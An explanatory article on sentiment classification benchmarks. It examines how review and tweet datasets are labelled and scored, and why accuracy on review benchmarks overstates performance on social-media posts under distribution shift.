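# Sentiment analysis from review benchmarks to social-media posts: distribution shift and overstated gains

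## What does a sentiment benchmark measure?

Sentiment analysis, also known as opinion mining, is the use of computers to work out what opinion or feeling a text expresses. Its most common task is sentiment classification, in which a program gives a text one label, usually positive or negative, often with neutral as a third choice. Companies run such classifiers over customer feedback. Political scientists, economists and market researchers run them over social media, where they seldom care about any single message. According to *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019), most studies of Twitter aim to estimate the share of messages that are for or against something.

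Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled texts with a rule for scoring a program's answers. Most sentiment benchmarks consist of reviews, and scores on reviews are now very high. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) traces accuracy on the standard film-review benchmarks from about 82% for the early systems to 97–98% for large language models. Those figures hold for film reviews labelled and scored in one way. Their implications for tweets depend on how people make the labels and the scores.

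### Two, three or five classes

In a two-class scheme, every text has to be labeled positive or negative. A three-class scheme adds neutral. A five-class scheme also splits positive and negative into strong and weak, much like the five-star ratings on Amazon, Yelp or TripAdvisor.

The number of classes in a benchmark greatly affects the score. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built a two-class and a five-class benchmark from the same pool of Amazon reviews and ran the same models on both. The lowest error rate was 4.93% with two classes and 40.43% with five. With five classes, a model has to distinguish four-star reviews from five-star ones, rather than just positive reviews from negative ones.

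A review usually gets its label from the score its writer gave, without anyone reading the text. In the IMDb corpus of film reviews, the file 200_8.txt is review number 200, which counts as positive because the reviewer gave the film 8 out of 10. For a social-media post, someone has to read the text to label it. One example given to annotators for a Twitter benchmark is a football fan's remark that a "Saturday without Leeds United" doesn't feel normal. The correct label is negative for the tweet as a whole, but highly positive for the fan's feeling towards Leeds United. Another example, from the following year's guidelines by Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019), in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, is "Apple releases a new update of its OS", which is neutral on both counts.

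### Reviews come with labels

Reviews became the standard material because they came with labels. In 2002, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan chose film reviews for *Thumbs up?*, one of the first machine-learning studies of sentiment, partly because large online collections existed and partly because many reviewers gave a star or numerical rating that a script could extract. They therefore "did not need to hand-label the data". They sorted the reviews by rating into positive, neutral and negative, and set the neutral ones aside. This left 752 negative and 1,301 positive reviews, from which they drew 700 of each. They also deleted the ratings from the text so that a classifier could not use them.

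Later corpora mostly follow the same recipe with more data. Zhang and LeCun (2015), in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, started with 34.7 million Amazon reviews, of which 20.7 million had five stars. They removed duplicates and kept texts of 100 to 1,014 characters. They labeled one and two stars negative and four and five positive, and dropped three-star reviews because some of them lean neither way. Then they sampled two million reviews from each class, although positive reviews outnumber negative ones by about six to one in the raw collection. The benchmark score therefore measures how well a classifier separates fairly clear praise from fairly clear complaint when the two are equally common, a mix not found in any real stream of text, including Amazon's own reviews.

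The IMDb corpus also leaves out reviews with middling ratings. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the README in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, negative reviews are those rated 4 out of 10 or lower, and positive reviews are those rated 7 or higher.

Researchers disagree about how to label three-star reviews. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun describe their two-class corpus of reviews from Yelp, which covers restaurants and other businesses, as counting one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive. That description omits five-star reviews and may contain a mistake, but taken literally it makes three-star Yelp reviews positive, whereas the Amazon corpus excludes reviews with that rating. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) needed three classes, so they counted three-star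 reviews as neutral. They were unhappy with the result because three stars can mean that the reviewer had no strong feelings or that the reviewer loved the food and hated the service.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, is a partial exception to the recipe. It was built from film-review snippets already labelled by the reviewers' overall verdicts, half positive and half negative. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues split these into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases and paid three people to rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. These readers judged many of the sentences neutral, even though every one came from a review with a definite verdict. The two-class version, SST-2, drops the neutral sentences, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*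 (2014).

Some review corpora have no sentiment labels. *OpinRank Review Dataset* (Ganesan and Zhai, 2011) includes about 259,000 TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in ten cities and lists the date, title and full text as the fields for each review. Anyone training or scoring a sentiment classifier on these reviews has to find labels elsewhere.

### Tweets need annotators

A tweet has no star rating, so someone has to decide what sentiment it expresses. In the best-known Twitter benchmarks, paid workers who don't know whoever wrote the tweet make that decision. These benchmarks come from SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language task and data.

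For the first round, Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2013 Task 2*, gathered tweets that mentioned popular people, products and events. They removed every tweet that lacked a word with a clearly positive or negative entry in a sentiment dictionary, because the classes were too uneven without this filter. Even a Twitter benchmark is therefore not a plain sample of Twitter. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled each tweet, at three cents per job. The organisers used the majority label and discarded ties. They also merged "objective" with "neutral" because the workers often confused them.

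The 2016 round used a five-point scale, on which people agree less often, and a different way of settling disputes. If three of the five annotators chose the same label, that label stood. Otherwise the organisers turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2, took the average and mapped it to the nearest label. They moved the cut-offs slightly (to 0.4 and 1.4 on the positive side) so that fewer tweets would end up neutral. If two annotators say positive, two say negative and one says neutral, the average is 0 and the tweet becomes neutral, even though four of the five annotators saw an opinion in it.

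Annotators often disagree about a tweet's sentiment. Of the 20,632 test tweets in 2016, all five annotators agreed on 2,760 and a majority agreed on another 9,944. The organisers labelled the other 7,928, or 38%, by averaging the annotations. In earlier rounds they had dropped tweets without a majority, about half of the total, so the 2016 test set includes disputed tweets that the older sets would have left out.

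Readers can disagree just as much about reviews. When Potts and colleagues showed five workers the sentence "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", three called it mixed and two called it negative. Star ratings don't record this disagreement, because only the author rates each review.

### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

A benchmark normally has three parts. A classifier learns from the training set, and its developers use the development set to choose settings and compare versions. They should leave the test set untouched until the end, so that the final score comes from texts that did not influence those choices. In 2016 SemEval supplied 6,000 new tweets for training, 2,000 for development, another 2,000 for trial evaluations, and the 20,632 test tweets.

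The simplest score is accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It works well enough on the balanced two-class review corpora, where a classifier that always gives the same label scores 50%, but badly when one class is much bigger than the others. On the raw Amazon collection without its three-star reviews, a classifier that labels every review positive would be 86% accurate.

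F1 is a score for one class at a time. Take the positive class. Precision is the share of the classifier's "positive" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the truly positive texts that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes equally, so a class of ten texts counts as much as a class of eighty.

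Here is an invented example with 100 posts, of which 80 are neutral, 10 positive and 10 negative.

| True label | Answer: positive | Answer: neutral | Answer: negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral | 1 | 78 | 1 | 80 |
| Negative | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The classifier labels 4 + 78 + 2 = 84 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 84%, but it misses six of the ten positive posts and eight of the ten negative ones. For the positive class, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/10, so F1 is 0.53. For the negative class, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/10, so F1 is 0.31. The neutral class has an F1 of 0.91. Macro-F1, the average of the three F1 scores, is 0.58. A program that labeled every post neutral would have 80% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.30.

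Until 2016 the Twitter competitions' official score for whole tweets averaged the F1 of the positive and negative classes only. Calling a neutral tweet positive still lowered the score, because it reduced the precision of the positive class, but labeling a neutral tweet correctly earned no direct credit. The classifier in the table would score 0.42 on this measure. In 2017 Rosenthal and colleagues made average recall over all three classes the main measure, on which the same classifier would score 0.53.

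*NRC-Canada* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu, 2013) reports a baseline score of 29.19 out of 100 for a program that answers "positive" to every test tweet of 2013. About 41% of those tweets were positive, so the program's precision on that class is 0.41, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.58. Its F1 for negative is zero, and the average of the two is 0.29. The paper's own system won the competition with 69.02. The 26-point gap between that score and the 95% accuracy on Amazon reviews does not measure how much performance drops on tweets, because the 95% is an accuracy over two balanced classes and the 69.02 is an average of two F1 scores on a three-class task.

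Average scores on reviews can also hide poor performance on one class. Potts and colleagues trained a three-class model mostly on review data and tested it on Yelp reviews, where its macro-F1 was 79.7. The F1 scores behind that average were 90.5 for positive, 89.1 for negative and 59.4 for neutral. Two-class benchmarks leave out the neutral class, so they would not reveal its low score.

### What a random split can tell

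A domain is a body of text with its own joint distribution of texts and labels, meaning how often each text occurs with each label. Hotel reviews are one domain and tweets are another. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used on. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model is applied.

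The benchmark's Amazon reviews come from one distribution, P, and tweets come from another, Q. Zhang and LeCun drew their training and test reviews at random from the same pool, so a classifier's test accuracy estimates its expected accuracy under P. With 400,000 test reviews and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is only about 0.03 of a percentage point. But the test set contains no tweets, so the result would be the same whether the classifier's accuracy on tweets was 94% or 60%. Adding more Amazon reviews to the test set would only make the estimate of accuracy under P more precise.

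A cue that helps a classifier on film reviews can mislead it on tweets. Pang and colleagues noticed from the word counts of their film reviews that a question mark is a useful sign of a negative review, because of sentences like "What was the director thinking?" A classifier that learns this cue will score better on every random split of those reviews, because the cue is equally common in both halves. But one of SemEval's example tweets opens with "Why would you still wear shorts when it's this cold?!" and its overall label is positive; the writer is enjoying how the British behave at the first bit of sun. One tweet can't show how often the cue fails on Twitter, and neither can a test set of film reviews, however large it is.

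Some benchmark makers split their data more strictly. The IMDb corpus has no film in both the training and test sets, so a classifier gains little by memorising the names of popular films and their actors. The SemEval organisers likewise chose test topics that don't occur in the training tweets. Both precautions make the score more trustworthy within the domain, but the training and test data still share the same website, kind of writing and labelling rule.

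Some domains are closer to each other than others. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) treats SST and IMDb as close, since both contain film reviews, and Yelp's restaurant reviews as more distant. Even among reviews, accuracy varies by domain. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney ran one method on several kinds of review and got 84% accuracy for cars and 66% for films. But a shift in domain doesn't always lower scores much. Nakov and colleagues describe mobile-phone text messages as "out-of-domain" for systems trained on tweets, yet Mohammad and colleagues' system scored 68.46 on them, almost as high as its score on tweets.

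The source domain is easier to name for some kinds of classifier than for others. A fine-tuned model is a pretrained language model trained further on labelled examples of the task, so its source domain is the one those examples came from. In zero-shot use, a language model gets only an instruction, such as to label a tweet as positive, neutral or negative. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a handful of labelled examples.

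## How do social-media posts differ from reviews?

Reviews and posts can differ in which texts people write, in how common each kind of opinion is, and in which label is correct for the same text. Any of these differences can make a classifier trained on reviews fail on posts, but the fix depends on the difference. For example, a classifier needs training on posts to handle new vocabulary, but it needs a different set of labels if it has no neutral class.

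### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for a text, Y for its label and P(X,Y) for their joint distribution, which factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how often each text occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the text. P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) is how often each text occurs within a class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each kind of shift by changing one factor and holding the other fixed.

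Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(X), changes, but the probability of each sentiment given a text, P(Y|X), stays the same. "Ngl this phone slaps" is praise on both Amazon and Twitter, but people write it far more often on Twitter, so the reviews used to train a classifier may not contain those words. Under label shift, the distribution of sentiments, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of texts within each sentiment, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, Twitter would have many more neutral texts than Amazon, but neutral texts would look alike on both sites.

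Under concept shift, P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an input, changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. In sentiment analysis, a five-star review that says only "Arrived on Tuesday" counts as positive, because the label comes from the stars. As a tweet, the same text would probably count as neutral, because an annotator would see no opinion in it.

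A text does not always have a single correct label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the text, and a fixed label as the special case in which one label has probability 1. The general version is necessary for sentiment data because annotators often disagree.

When labels are uncertain, the kinds of shift overlap. Suppose an invented post, "well, that happened", is equally frequent among neutral and negative texts and is never positive. If the two classes are equally common, the post is neutral half the time. If neutral texts are seven times as common as negative ones, it is neutral seven times out of eight. "Neutral" becomes the best guess even though the labelling rule is the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which deals with estimating how common each class is, lists P(Y|X),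 the probability of a label given the text, among the things that change under label shift.

That paper studies concept shift only where P(X) stays constant, because a problem in which all four probabilities changed would be "essentially unlearnable". A move from Amazon reviews to tweets can change all four. If it does, measuring how well a classifier works requires labelled tweets. Authors also use the terms differently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) lists "full shift" alongside covariate and label shift. Potts and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in what "neutral" means, which is concept shift under the definitions above.

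### Length, wording and topics

The most visible difference is length. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared sentiment corpora in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* while building BOSS, a benchmark for testing models on data unlike their training data. Their Amazon reviews average about 72 words in the training set and 55 in the test set, while SemEval's tweets average 19 or 20. Yelp reviews average about 132 words and IMDb's film reviews about 234. But short texts are not unique to Twitter, since the film-review sentences in SST also average 19 words.

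Posts are not always much shorter than reviews. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of local places and Reddit comments in three varieties of English. In Australian English the reviews averaged 64 words and the comments 52. The gap was wider in Indian English (44 and 27) and British English (72 and 38).

Yuan and colleagues also measured how similar the corpora are in meaning. They used SimCSE, a model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of each corpus and took the cosine between two averages, scaled so that identical corpora score 100. Amazon reviews and SemEval tweets scored 24.74, while Amazon and Yelp reviews scored 49.22. The two film-review corpora, IMDb and SST, scored 84.62.

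However, these scores don't cleanly separate reviews from tweets. Yelp and SST, both review corpora, scored only 19.43, lower than any pair that includes the tweets. IMDb's film reviews were closer to the tweets (46.95) than to Amazon's product reviews (36.67). The measure probably reflects mainly subject matter, since IMDb and SST are close despite a twelvefold difference in length. Using a single average for each corpus also discards the variety within it, which is much of what makes Twitter hard.

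Social-media posts can differ from reviews in spelling and slang. Sidarenka (2019), in *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter*, quotes an English tweet that begins "u must be talkin bout the paper". A classifier that counts words treats "talkin" and "talking" as unrelated, so what it learns about one doesn't apply to the other. Rewriting tweets in standard spelling would fix that, but it would also remove useful signals. Sidarenka cites earlier work by Brody and Diakopoulos in which stretched words, as in "soooooo strong", were a good sign that a sentence contained an opinion. Removing emoji and hashtags would cause the same problem, because a single symbol after a plain statement can be the only sign of the writer's opinion.

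Some posts also mix languages. Srirag and colleagues ran a language identifier over their texts, and it assigned English an average probability of 0.99 for Google reviews from India but 0.87 for comments from Indian Reddit forums. They attribute the lower figure to comments that combine English with another language.

Posts also depend more on context than reviews do. A review appears on the page of the product it describes, and its writer usually explains the verdict to strangers. A tweet may answer another tweet or comment on a picture, so the text alone may not show what "this is amazing" refers to. Datasets often leave out the hardest of these cases. Suzuki, Miyauchi and colleagues (2022), in *A Japanese Dataset for Subjective and Objective Sentiment Polarity Classification*, excluded posts with images or links because they wanted to study emotion in the text itself.

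Social-media posts also cover a wider range of topics than reviews, which are about things for sale. Mejova and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crossing Media Streams with Sentiment*, expected reviews to be good training data for texts about products and services but little help for texts about economic policy or social anxiety. They didn't test this, because all of their topics were consumer products and restaurants.

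### Posts without an opinion

Mejova and Srinivasan gathered blog posts, reviews and tweets about the same 37 films, music albums, phones, computer games and restaurants, which makes their collection useful for studying label shift. If tweets about elections contain fewer opinions than reviews of phones, the cause could be either Twitter or elections. Using the same topics for every source removes this ambiguity. They took popular items from sites such as IMDb and Yelp, dropped any item with fewer than 50 results in one of the three sources, and sampled 100 results where there were more.

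Three workers on Mechanical Turk read each blog post and tweet. They first decided whether it was about the item, and then judged its sentiment towards the item as positive, negative, mixed or absent. The majority answer became the label. The reviews' labels came from their star ratings, with one or two stars counted as negative, three as mixed, and four or five as positive.

| Label | Reviews (3,589) | Blog posts on topic (1,111) | Tweets on topic (2,840) |
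| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 77% | 56% | 36% |
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Mixed | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| No sentiment | no such class | 21% | 45% |
| No majority, or "can't tell" | no such class | 6% | 7% |

The largest class of tweets, those with no sentiment, is missing from the reviews. This is partly because people rarely write a review without having an opinion, and partly because the labels come from star ratings, which can't show that a text has no sentiment. A review that only retold the plot of a film would still be labelled positive if it came with five stars.

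Reviews and tweets hardly differ in their balance of praise and complaint. Among texts that are clearly positive or negative, 87% of the reviews and 84% of the tweets are positive. (The paper's text gives 92% for tweets, but its counts, 1,028 positive and 190 negative, give 84%.) On these topics, the label shift comes mostly from tweets that express no view of the item.

A two-class classifier has to label each of those tweets positive or negative. Suppose it is right on 90% of the 1,218 tweets that are clearly one or the other, or 1,096 tweets. It can't be right on any of the other 1,622, so its accuracy on all the on-topic tweets is 1,096 / 2,840, or about 39%. On the reviews, the same 90% would give about 80% overall, because the mixed reviews are the only ones it must get wrong.

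Raising the classifier's accuracy on the clear tweets from 90% to 95% adds only two points to the overall accuracy, and even a perfect two-class classifier would reach only 43%. The 204 tweets in the table's last row arguably shouldn't count because they have no settled label, but excluding them only raises the 39% to 42%. Someone could also filter out the tweets without an opinion first, but finding them is a separate task that two-class review benchmarks don't test.

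The share of such tweets depends on the topic. It was 30% for phones and 54% for music albums. Complaints varied even more, from 1% of tweets about albums to 21% of tweets about phones.

SemEval's tweets cover a wider range of subjects, and a similar share of them are neutral. In the 2017 test set of Rosenthal and colleagues, 48% of the 12,284 tweets are neutral, 32% negative and 19% positive, so the imagined classifier would be right on about 47%. The training data for the same task are 45% neutral, but positive tweets outnumber negative ones by five to two, so a team could face label shift even when its training and test data both come from Twitter.

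Neutral posts probably make up a larger share of Twitter than of these benchmarks, because SemEval filtered for tweets containing sentiment words. Before filtering, the tweets that Nakov and colleagues collected for the 2016 round were "greatly skewed towards the neutral class".

Social-media posts also differ from reviews in their balance of praise and complaint. In Srirag and colleagues' data, 73–75% of the Google reviews are positive, compared with 12–32% of the Reddit comments, which date from 2024. Neither figure is a natural rate, because the researchers kept only two-star and four-star reviews and discarded texts with no apparent polarity. The Reddit comments also came mostly from forums about countries, cities and politics, so the contrast reflects differences in subject as well as platform.

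### The same text with a different label

A three-star review and a neutral tweet both fall in the middle of the scale, but the review may be mixed, while the tweet often expresses no opinion. Potts and colleagues asked workers to relabel SST's development set, with "no sentiment" and "mixed" as separate choices. Of the sentences that SST counts as neutral, the workers found no sentiment in only 44, or about a fifth. They called 64 positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and reached no majority on 25. By contrast, more than 80% of SST's positive and negative labels stayed the same.

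This mismatch affects training because a classifier can't satisfy both definitions of "neutral". Potts and colleagues took a model trained on older sentiment data, mostly reviews, and trained it further on sentences whose neutral label meant "no sentiment". Its F1 rose steadily on the new neutral class but fell sharply on the neutral classes of the older datasets.

The cut-off between classes can also differ between datasets. A film review with a rating of 7 out of 10 is positive in the IMDb corpus but mixed under Mejova and Srinivasan's rule for ten-point scales, which counts everything from 4 to 7 as mixed. A classifier that gave this review the same label in both datasets would be wrong on one of them.

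A deeper difference is that reviewers choose their own star ratings, while readers annotate social-media posts. Suzuki and colleagues measured the effect of who does the labeling by having 60 people label their own past posts, 35,000 in all, on a five-point scale from strong negative to strong positive. Three other people then read every post and estimated the writer's feeling. The readers' average label had the opposite sign in only 4–9% of the posts that the writers considered positive or negative. But the readers saw weaker feelings than the writers reported, judging 33% of the mildly positive posts and 24% of the strongly positive ones to be neutral.

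Since the texts are identical, the whole difference is concept shift, and it has a large effect on scores. A pretrained language model fine-tuned on readers' labels matched the readers' labels on 61.5% of test posts and the writers' labels on 43.6% of the same test posts. Training on the writers' labels didn't help, as that model matched the writers on only 39.1%. Part of what a writer feels is probably not in the text. Consistency may also matter, because the same three readers labelled the training and test posts, whereas the writers in the test set were new to the model.

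Something similar seems to hold for reviews. *Toward Automatic Understanding of the Function of Affective Language in Support Groups* (2016) reports that Maks and Vossen found in 2013 that readers' scores for review texts matched the language more reliably than the reviewers' own ratings did. Even among reviews, therefore, a benchmark labelled by stars measures something slightly different from one labelled by readers.

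Labels for posts also differ in what the sentiment is about. Mejova and Srinivasan's workers judged sentiment towards a named item, so a tweet complaining about the rain outside the cinema has no sentiment towards the film. SemEval's main task uses the sentiment of the whole message, so the same tweet is negative. Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, used tweets with mood labels and counted joviality and serenity as positive, and fatigue, hostility and sadness as negative. "Exhausted, going to bed" would be negative in their data, although it expresses no opinion.

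Sarcasm can also be more common in social-media posts than in reviews. Srirag and colleagues' annotators found it in 13–42% of the Reddit comments but in at most 7% of the Google reviews. If "oh great, another update" is usually sincere in reviews but usually sarcastic on Reddit, the same words are more likely to be negative on Reddit. Sarcastic tweets don't all have the same label, either. Of the 86 tweets with the hashtag #sarcasm in *SemEval-2014 Task 9* (2019), 40 are negative, 33 positive and 13 neutral.

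### Do words change polarity between domains?

A popular explanation for failures across domains is that a word can be positive in one domain and negative in another. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020) give the example of "crush" in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*. A general sentiment lexicon, which lists words with their usual polarity, marks "crush" as negative, but a good blender crushes ice. Their examples from tweets about films include "wanna watch it so bad" and "insanely brilliant". If such flips were common, a classifier trained on reviews would often mistake praise in tweets for complaint.

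Mansour and colleagues looked for words and two-word phrases whose sentiment flips between domains. They compared 27 domains (25 Amazon product categories, hotel reviews and tweets). In each domain, they ranked terms by how strongly they were associated with positive or negative texts and kept the top 1,000. They then examined the terms that many domains shared. Only 42 appeared in the lists of 15 domains, and only 13 in the lists of 20.

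Most of these words kept their polarity in every domain where they appeared. "Waste" was negative in all 20 of its domains. "Highly" was positive in 22 of 23, and the exception, Tools & Hardware, may be due to chance because it had only 28 labelled reviews. "Refund" was negative in almost all of its 20 domains, but not in Gourmet Food.

In the same experiment, two domains shared on average only about 12% of their words and phrases. Some of this low overlap is expected because two-word phrases are often rare, but it suggests that a new domain will more often contain cues that were missing from the classifier's training data than cues whose sentiment is reversed. Missing cues are a form of covariate shift, which more varied training data can reduce.

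This finding about whether words flip sentiment covers only words that were among the strongest cues in many domains. That favours all-purpose words such as "excellent" and "terrible" and leaves out slang that matters only on Twitter. Twitter was also only one of the 27 domains, with 2,000 tweets labelled by mood.

All the reviews had either one star or five, the ratings where opinions are plainest. Such reviews are easier to classify. When Srirag and colleagues trained the same small language model on different ratings, its macro-F1 was 0.96 with one-star and five-star reviews and 0.79 with two-star and four-star ones. Mansour and colleagues also had no neutral class, so they could not have noticed a word that expresses praise in reviews but little sentiment in tweets, like the "good" in "good morning".

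Even a few words with flipped polarity can lower accuracy on the sentences that contain them. Wang and colleagues used their method to search a lexicon of 6,789 words for those whose listed polarity was wrong for film tweets. They checked only the top 20 candidates and found 15 such words, so there may be more. Correcting the 15 raised the accuracy of a classifier that adds up word scores from 56.72% to 84.91%. But all 305 test sentences contained at least one word that the methods under comparison had detected, so the gain on film tweets in general would be smaller.

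Wang and colleagues add that classifiers trained on labelled examples don't need this correction, because they learn each word's polarity from the data. That holds when the examples come from the target domain. A classifier trained on blender reviews is unlikely to have learned that wanting to see a film "so bad" is positive, unless it learned this from other text during pretraining.

Word polarity can also vary between groups of posters. In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) built a separate lexicon for each of 250 Reddit communities. They started with a few words of known polarity, such as "love" and "hate", and spread their scores to words used in similar contexts. "Soft" was negative in a sports forum and positive in a forum about women's perspectives, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative only in the second.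 For the most strongly polar words that the two forums shared, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.41, where 1 would mean the same order. Nobody labelled the comments by hand, so some of this disagreement may be noise. Mansour and colleagues treated Twitter as a single domain, so their comparison can't detect differences between communities on the site.

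## How much accuracy is lost when a review-trained classifier reads tweets?

In most direct measurements, a classifier trained on reviews scores 20 to 40 points out of 100 below the study's baseline when tested on tweets. The range is wide because the studies use different baselines and measures. One study found no loss on one of its measures.

These measurements date from 2012 to 2023 and cover classifiers that are now outdated: statistical models of short word sequences, small neural networks and an early pretrained language model. Measurements of the same shift with newer fine-tuned models are hard to find. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists the 2023 benchmark among its tests of how models handle text unlike their training data.

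### A loss in accuracy but not in F1

Mejova and Srinivasan had matched their blog posts, reviews and tweets by topic, so they could change only the source of the training texts. For each of their five categories, such as films or phones, they trained a logistic regression on two thirds of the texts from one source and tested it on a third of the texts from another, repeating this three times. They used one classifier to detect positive texts and another to detect negative ones, and counted mixed texts as both.

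They compared each of these "foreign" classifiers with a "native" one, trained on the same source as the test texts. In 43 of 60 comparisons, the foreign classifier did better or showed no statistically significant difference. They concluded that classifiers trained on one source can generally be used on another.

The count of 43 is generous because it includes foreign classifiers that matched the native one on either accuracy or F1. Counting only matches on accuracy reduces the number to 26. Classifiers trained on reviews and tested on tweets matched native ones in 8 of 10 cases on F1 but only 2 of 10 on accuracy.

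When there are few examples, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two classifiers perform equally well. Only 20 of the 731 tweets about albums were negative or mixed. On negative album tweets, the native classifier had an F1 of 0.333 and the one trained on blog posts had an F1 of zero, but the difference was not statistically significant. An F1 of zero means that the classifier didn't correctly identify any negative tweets.

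When Mejova and Srinivasan pooled the five categories, the positive classifier trained on reviews had an accuracy of 0.448 on tweets, compared with 0.692 for the one trained on tweets. But the two classifiers had almost identical F1 scores, 0.669 and 0.668.

A classifier that calls most texts positive can produce this pattern. If it called all 2,840 on-topic tweets positive, it would be right about the 1,157 that are positive or mixed, so its accuracy would be 41% but its F1 would be 0.58, much like the always-positive baseline on the 2013 SemEval tweets. A more careful classifier that found 60% of the 1,157, and was right about 60% of the tweets it called positive, would have an F1 of only 0.60 but an accuracy of 67%. Its accuracy would be higher because it would correctly reject most of the other tweets, and the F1 of the positive class doesn't count those correct rejections.

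This explains the pattern but not the exact figures. If 44.8% of a classifier's answers are right, its F1 is highest when every right answer is a correctly identified positive text:

2 × 0.448 / (2 × 0.448 + 0.552) = 0.619

The published F1 of 0.669 is above that limit, so it can't have been calculated from the same predictions as the accuracy of 0.448. Several of the single-category scores have the same problem. The F1 scores are therefore doubtful, which weakens the finding of no loss on F1.

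The accuracy figures fit what is known about the texts. About 89% of the training reviews were positive or mixed, and none had the label "no sentiment". A classifier trained on them had little reason to learn what a text without an opinion looks like. If that is the main problem, the loss should be larger for topics with more such tweets, and it is:

| Category | Tweets with no sentiment | Accuracy on tweets, review-trained | Accuracy on tweets, tweet-trained | Loss in points |
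| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | 30% | 0.513 | 0.610 | 10 |
| Restaurants | 37% | 0.539 | 0.696 | 16 |
| Games | 49% | 0.365 | 0.709 | 34 |
| Films | 52% | 0.367 | 0.705 | 34 |
| Albums | 54% | 0.380 | 0.787 | 41 |

Five categories is a small sample, but the blog-post results support the same conclusion. About a fifth of the on-topic posts had no sentiment, and the pooled positive classifier trained on them had an accuracy of 0.620 on tweets, even though it had less than a third as many training texts as the review-trained classifier.

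The loss was smaller for the classifiers that detect negative texts. On tweets, the pooled review-trained classifier had an accuracy of 0.762 and an F1 of 0.311, compared with 0.862 and 0.450 for the native classifier. The accuracies mean little here, because a program that labeled no tweets negative would score higher than both, at about 0.89.

### Ready-made tools

Not all review-trained classifiers tend to answer "positive". *SentiBench* (Ribeiro, Araújo and colleagues, 2015) tested 24 ready-made sentiment tools on 18 labelled datasets without training them further. One was the neural network that Socher and colleagues had trained on film-review sentences. On 6,087 SemEval tweets from 2013, its three-class macro-F1 was 22.25, while the best tool, Umigon, scored 61.27. Umigon is a word list with added rules, designed for tweets.

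The network failed by labeling most tweets negative. It found 91% of the negative tweets, but only 15% of the tweets it labeled negative really were, which implies that it gave that label to about 83% of all the tweets. Its accuracy was 22.5%, less than half of what a program would get by always answering "neutral". A surplus of bad reviews in the training data can't explain the excess of negative labels, because the training sentences came from reviews that were half positive and half negative.

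On the easier two-class task, which leaves out neutral texts, the network ranked 7th of the 24 tools on reviews but 23rd on social networks. Its rank on reviews is probably too high, because Ribeiro and colleagues list the same film-review collection as both the network's original validation data and one of their three review datasets.

Some tools based on word lists did much better. The Opinion Lexicon, built for product reviews, scored 57.38 on the same SemEval tweets, four points below Umigon. In the two-class test, it ranked 5th on reviews and 7th on social networks. This fits the earlier finding by Mansour and colleagues that the strongest opinion words mostly keep their polarity across domains. But SenticNet, which also relies on a lexicon, fell from 2nd on reviews to 17th on social networks.

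SentiBench is less useful for measuring the average loss. None of its three review datasets has enough neutral texts for the three-class test, so reviews and tweets can be compared only with two classes. In the two-class test, Ribeiro and colleagues scored each tool only on the texts it labeled positive or negative. SentiStrength had the best macro-F1 on the SemEval tweets, 88.66, but it labeled only 29% of them positive or negative.

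Scores also varied a lot between sets of tweets. With three classes, the best tool's macro-F1 ranged from 46.66 on tweets about a political debate to 74.58 on a small set of random tweets. How far a review-trained tool's score drops on tweets therefore depends partly on which tweets the researchers chose.

### Reviews compared with other training texts

A fairer test uses one kind of model throughout and changes only its training texts. Von Grünigen, Weilenmann and colleagues (2017), in *Potential and Limitations of Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, came close to this with a convolutional network, a neural network that detects short patterns anywhere in a text. They trained it on eight corpora in turn and tested each version on all eight. Two of the corpora contain tweets, three contain reviews, and the others contain news, quotations and headlines.

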